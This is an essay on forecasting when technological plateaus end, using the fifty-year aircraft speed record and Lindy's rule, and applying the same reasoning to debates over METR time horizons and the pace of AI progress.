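The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Lindy's rule scores 0.19 on the six forecasts. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and always answering that growth was certain to continue would score 0.17. Six forecasts are too few to rank the methods, but Lindy's rule did not do noticeably better than always predicting growth.

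### Gott's argument for the rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave the rule its best-known justification. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, quotes Gott's account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott thought he had arrived at a random point in the Wall's existence, so there was a 50% chance he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. In that case it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

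The name refers to the idea, associated with Copernicus, that an observer does not occupy a special position. If someone observes a process at a random time in its life, the share of that life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A process that is *T* years old will end within *t* years if that share is greater than *T*/(*T* + *t*), which has a probability of 1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*), or *t*/(*T* + *t*).

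Gott usually gives a 95% range for how much longer something will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. In 1965 this range would have been 1.6 to about 2,400 more years of growth in the speed record. If growth ended in 1976, the forecast would have been correct but too broad to be of much use.

*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports several tests of the formula. Gott recorded the ages of 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his paper appeared. Forty had since closed, all within the predicted range. The formula's predictions were right for 295 of the 313 world leaders in power that day and wrong for 17, with one case undecided.

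He also applied it to the largest one-day fall in the Dow Jones share index, a record of 554 points that had stood for 723 days in October 1999. Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the index would break this record, or that people would stop recording it, between November 1999 and the end of 2076. The index fell by 617 points in one day in April 2000.

In these tests, the ranges contained the right answer about as often as Gott promised, but the rule may not be the best available forecast, because other information can narrow the range greatly. When Gott published his paper, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the rule gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days. Using the limit of two terms and the history of earlier presidents, Gott narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left office 2,795 days after publication.

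### Objections to the rule

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's reasoning works only for something whose age is unknown. Once the age is known, the forecast must depend on how long such things usually last. If *Q*(*T*) is the chance of lasting at least *T* years, then something that has reached age *T* will last another *t* years with a chance of

*Q*(*T* + *t*)/*Q*(*T*).

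This gives Lindy's rule only if *Q* is proportional to 1/*T*, so that something is half as likely to reach 100 years as to reach 50. Human lifespans do not follow this pattern. If they did, a 60-year-old would have an even chance of reaching 120.

In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six oldest, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. He replied that the formula applies to a randomly chosen dog, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. Caves agreed about the randomly chosen dog, but pointed out that Gott's predictions concern particular things of known age. By 2008 all six dogs had died.

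In a case closer to the speed record, a new record has the same known chance of appearing every year. The age of the old record then makes no difference to the forecast, just as a radioactive atom's age does not affect its chance of decaying. Caves reports that Gott accepts this for a known rate of decay but defends his rule when the rate is unknown. His defence has some force for the speed record, because nobody knew in 1976 how likely a new record was in any given year, and a long wait is evidence that the chance is low.

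Caves still considers the rule the best choice when a forecaster can identify no relevant time scale. Aviation has such time scales, including the time needed to develop an aircraft and the length of a government programme.

People may also ask the question at a special moment. Gott says he would not use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. Similarly, people are likely to ask about aircraft speed just after somebody has broken the record. Alexander chose the speed record as an example of growth that had stopped, so the plateau's age at that time was not a random sample.

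### How long the record might last

By the same rule, the 1976 record, which has stood for fifty years, has about a 2% chance of being broken in the coming year, a 17% chance (10/60) within ten years, and a 50% chance by 2076.

The same rule would have done poorly soon after the record flight. In July 1977, it would have given the record a 2% chance of surviving until 2026, rising to 20% by 1986 and 40% by 1996. A forecaster who looked only at the lifetimes of earlier records would have done even worse, because none had lasted much more than eleven years.

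Today's 17% estimate does not account for current projects. NASA's apparent plan to return an SR-71 to flight is a reason to raise it, but only slightly, because that aircraft could barely break the record.

### Plateaus in other technologies

Other plateaus provide a check on these figures. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) lists 18 plateaus in 11 data series, including tall structures, bridges and locomotives. The plateaus lasted between 5 and 53 years and averaged 21, about the same as the periods of progress, which averaged 20.

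About three-quarters of the plateaus ended within the period covered by the data. The height of the tallest structure plateaued for 46 years from 1963, and the longest bridge span for 45 years from 1937. The land speed record, perhaps the most similar to the aircraft record, had plateaus of 12, 24 and 27 years from 1909, 1939 and 1970. The longest plateau, in the greatest altitude reached by people, had lasted 53 years and was continuing when the data ended.

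Twelve of the 18 plateaus lasted more than ten years. Only one is known to have reached fifty, although the farm tractor data end thirty years into a plateau that may have continued. These examples suggest that a ten-year-old plateau has roughly an 8% to 17% chance of reaching fifty years. In 1986, Lindy's rule would have given the speed record's plateau a 20% chance.

The agreement is only approximate. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and counted two marked slowdowns in particle accelerators. A forecaster in 1986 could not have used most of the long cases, because many of them ended later. Still, the cases suggest that a fifty-year plateau is unusual and that progress often resumes even after several decades.

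Growth can be fast shortly before it stops. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and then progress stopped for 19 years. The speed record likewise rose fastest in the decade before its plateau. A forecast based on a symmetrical S-curve would have predicted a long period of slowing growth before the plateau.

### Reasoning from engineering and economics

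An engineer or economist can use information beyond the speed record. The table shows what someone without access to secret documents could have used in 1965.

| Information | Available in 1965? | What it implied |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperatures at high speed and the strength of titanium | yes | titanium aircraft would reach a limit between about Mach 3 and 4 |
| X-15 flights | yes | crewed flight in general had no physical ceiling near the record |
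| The J58's limit of 427 °C for incoming air | no, secret | a top speed of about 3,550 km/h with that engine |
| Kennedy's case for missiles over fast bombers | yes | no large fleet of Mach 3 bombers |
| How well satellites could replace spy planes | only in part | less demand for a successor to the SR-71 |
| Concorde's sales and the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land | no, still in the future | little money from airlines for faster engines |

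Based on public engineering facts, a titanium aircraft could reach at most about Mach 4, or 4,250 km/h in the stratosphere, which is about 28% above the 1965 record. The record actually rose by 6%. The S-curves for 1966 had ceilings of 16,000 km/h or more.

The range applies only to titanium aircraft, so the forecaster also had to judge whether anyone would pay for a faster kind of aircraft that could carry a pilot and take off from a runway.

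A forecaster could have looked at the aircraft that customers had already ordered. The CIA chose Lockheed's A-12 in August 1959, and the closely related YF-12A set its record in May 1965, less than six years later. If no aircraft under development could beat the record, one not yet started was unlikely to do so within about five years.

In 1965 the publicly known candidates to break the record were the SR-71, the two B-70 prototypes and the planned supersonic airliners. None was meant to fly much faster than the existing record. Without calculating a ceiling, a forecaster could therefore have predicted with some confidence that the record would rise by no more than a few per cent before 1970. It did not rise in those years.

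This method depends on knowing about the projects. It would have failed in 1960, because the A-12 was secret, and in 1986 it would probably have wrongly predicted a new record because of the X-30.

Forecasting from current orders also works only a few years ahead. A forecaster in 1976 could not have used this method to predict a fifty-year plateau, because nobody yet knew which aircraft customers would order in the 1990s or later.

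## The speed record in arguments about AI progress

People on both sides of a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI) have cited the aircraft speed record. In May 2024 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, used a chart of aeroplane speeds to argue that the gains from scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) would run out. In May 2026 Scott Alexander used the record to argue that growth has to end eventually, but that nobody can infer from this alone when it will.

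### AI models since Narayanan's chart

The gains continued over the following two years. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score was 2% before OpenAI's o3 model and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives 94% for September 2026.

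Some of this progress came from a new method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason step by step before answering. Narayanan may therefore have been right about the original kind of scaling, much as H. E. Wimperis was right in 1937 about piston engines just before jets replaced them. But Todd still counts that kind of scaling among the methods working in October 2026. The chart has so far been wrong as a forecast for AI in general.

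Narayanan's later argument does not depend on a slowdown. He and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society over decades, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had adopted this view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

### Alexander's argument about timing

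Alexander complains in Astral Codex Ten that people who know growth must end tend to expect it to end at once. United Nations demographers kept forecasting that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries the rates kept falling. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, but solar power kept growing. His third example is an analysis of AI progress from the Wharton business school.

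He picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so the cases cannot show how often such forecasts fail. A similar list could be made of aircraft forecasts from the 1960s that made the opposite mistake.

Alexander also applies Lindy's rule to AI. He dates the current trend from 2019, which made it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 2/(2 + 7), or 22%. As with aircraft, the answer depends on the starting date. Counting from 2017, when he says dramatic improvement began, gives 18%, and counting from the release of o1-preview gives about 55%.

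The 22% also covers any change in the trend, including a speed-up, and one speed-up had already happened. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, puts annual growth on one widely used measure at about threefold before 2024 and tenfold since.

Alexander then puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI will never reach some dangerous level. If they claim to understand the process, he argues, they should present a model that covers the growth of data centres and the improvement of algorithms, and explain where existing models go wrong. Otherwise, they should accept Lindy's rule.

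This is a reasonable demand, but it applies equally to people who are confident that growth will continue. By Alexander's own rule, the trend has only a 41% chance (7/17) of lasting another ten years, which makes continued growth a serious possibility but not a safe assumption.

The forum post comes closer than most to meeting his demand, because it predicts a slowdown and gives a mechanism. Companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. If this training uses 1% of a company's computing power, the company can increase it fiftyfold without buying more chips. Once the training uses half, the company can at most double it without buying more. The post therefore predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027. An engineer who knew the temperature limit of the SR-71's engine could reason in the same way, but could also calculate a maximum speed.

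### The Wharton analysis

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

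*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 models, each among the best of its time, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). The curve's turning point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

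That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, so being off by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon itself. Predicting four minutes instead of two adds 4 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting four hours instead of two adds 14,400. The curve's shape therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, and only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed turning point.

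An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5, released two months after the turning point, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes near that figure, its ceiling is below about four and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts, one for a system's basic ability and one for reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The model multiplies the two, so gains in reasoning can keep the total growing after basic ability levels off. The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's curve stays close to METR's exponential curve until about July 2026, then levels off unless there is a new breakthrough.

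They proved that a product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first and eventually stops growing. In that simplified version, each factor's percentage growth falls from the start, so the product's percentage growth can only fall, and it cannot reproduce the speed-up after 2024. The fitted model can, because its reasoning part starts contributing only when reasoning models appear.

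The chance of another breakthrough depends partly on what counts as one. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks in 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024. The gaps shrink from 43 years to two, which suggests another will come soon, but recent advances may look more important now than they will in fifty years. A new engine was also not enough to raise the aircraft speed record. Ramjets had passed 3,500 km/h by 1957, but nobody ordered a crewed aircraft that would use one to break the record.

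### What later models scored

Models exceeded the ceiling of the simple S-curve almost immediately. METR had published a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, too late for Ge and colleagues' list. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Alexander cites the Opus 4.6 result against the Wharton team.

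The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is slightly above four and a half hours. METR (2026) had meanwhile enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which changed the estimates somewhat. The result does not rule out METR's old trend, because doubling every seven months from five hours would have given 6.4 hours, which is within the range.

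Ge and colleagues had written that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, without making a rigorous forecast of their own. A version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, keeps the claim that the turning point has passed and calls for stricter ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The point about fragility is sound, and METR itself rejects S-curves partly because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. But the same fragility undermines Ge and colleagues' estimate of a turning point in June 2025. Their stronger claim, that the data did not support exponential growth even in the short term, has fared badly.

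In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November from longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially. In November METR (2026) also judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check. The levelling-off that the two-part model predicted for the second half of 2026 has not appeared.

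### Forecasters who expected too little

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everybody had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although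 formal validation could take several years.

Forecasts that covered only 2025 were more accurate. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

These scores are a good reason to distrust people who have repeatedly predicted an early halt, but they are little help in forecasting the next ten years. The method that best forecast the aircraft speed record for 1966 gave the worst forecast for 1976.

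### Can anyone calculate a limit for AI?

An engineer in 1965 could calculate from public facts that a titanium aircraft would get too hot somewhere between Mach 3 and Mach 4. No comparable formula connects a model's computing power to the hardest task it can do. Alexander concedes that nobody knows why scaling works or whether it might stop. Forecasters therefore have less basis for predicting AI progress than they had for predicting aircraft speed, which weakens confident predictions of either a halt or continued growth.

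Sceptics can still calculate limits on the inputs to AI. By July 2026 customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach $24 trillion in five years, roughly a fifth of the world's output, and it could not keep tripling for much longer. This is the sceptics' best calculation, but it limits only growth that comes from spending more. Better algorithms could still produce more from the same computing power.

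AI also differs from aircraft in that it can help to build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

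### Buyers and substitutes

The comparison with aircraft helps the sceptics least on demand. Airlines bought only 14 Concordes. By contrast, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed that figure about half a year early. Todd estimates that workers used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which left plenty of room for sales to grow.

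Customers may buy a product in large numbers without paying for every further improvement. Airlines still buy thousands of aircraft, but none that fly faster than sound. Companies might likewise settle for cheap AI models, leaving the developers of the best ones without enough income to train successors. So far, customers have paid more as models improved.

Ballistic missiles removed the reason to build faster bombers, and satellites did much the same for spy planes. AI has no obvious substitute of this kind, because a machine that could do the same intellectual work would itself be AI. A missile could not set an aircraft record, but METR can test any model on its tasks, whatever method its developers used. A new kind of AI would therefore be part of the same trend as the models it replaced.

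This makes the AI trend less like the FAI's record and more like G. Harry Stine's curve of the fastest vehicles of every kind. Stine's curve kept rising after aircraft speeds levelled off because rockets took over, which supports Alexander. But the trend stopped holding when no faster vehicle succeeded the rocket.

Governments or companies could also decide to stop AI development. The ban on supersonic flight over land closed a market to supersonic airliners within a few years of their first flights, and a forecaster who looked only at engineering would not have predicted it.

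### What one number captures

Speed is easy to define, and the FAI can measure it to within a fraction of a per cent. Time horizons are much less exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which matters more for the dispute about a plateau, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

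Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked, but it does not explain away the recent gains.

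A more serious objection is that most of METR's original tasks came from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had clear goals that a computer could check. In the November tests, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard for Epoch's employees.

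*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has always warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, so a large gap is unsurprising. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizons. If that continues for longer than four months, sceptics will have good evidence that METR's chart overstates progress in useful work.

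A measure can also level off while AI keeps improving, just as the speed record stayed flat while uncrewed scramjets flew three times as fast. FrontierMath scores will soon level off because the best model is at 94% and the maximum is 100%.
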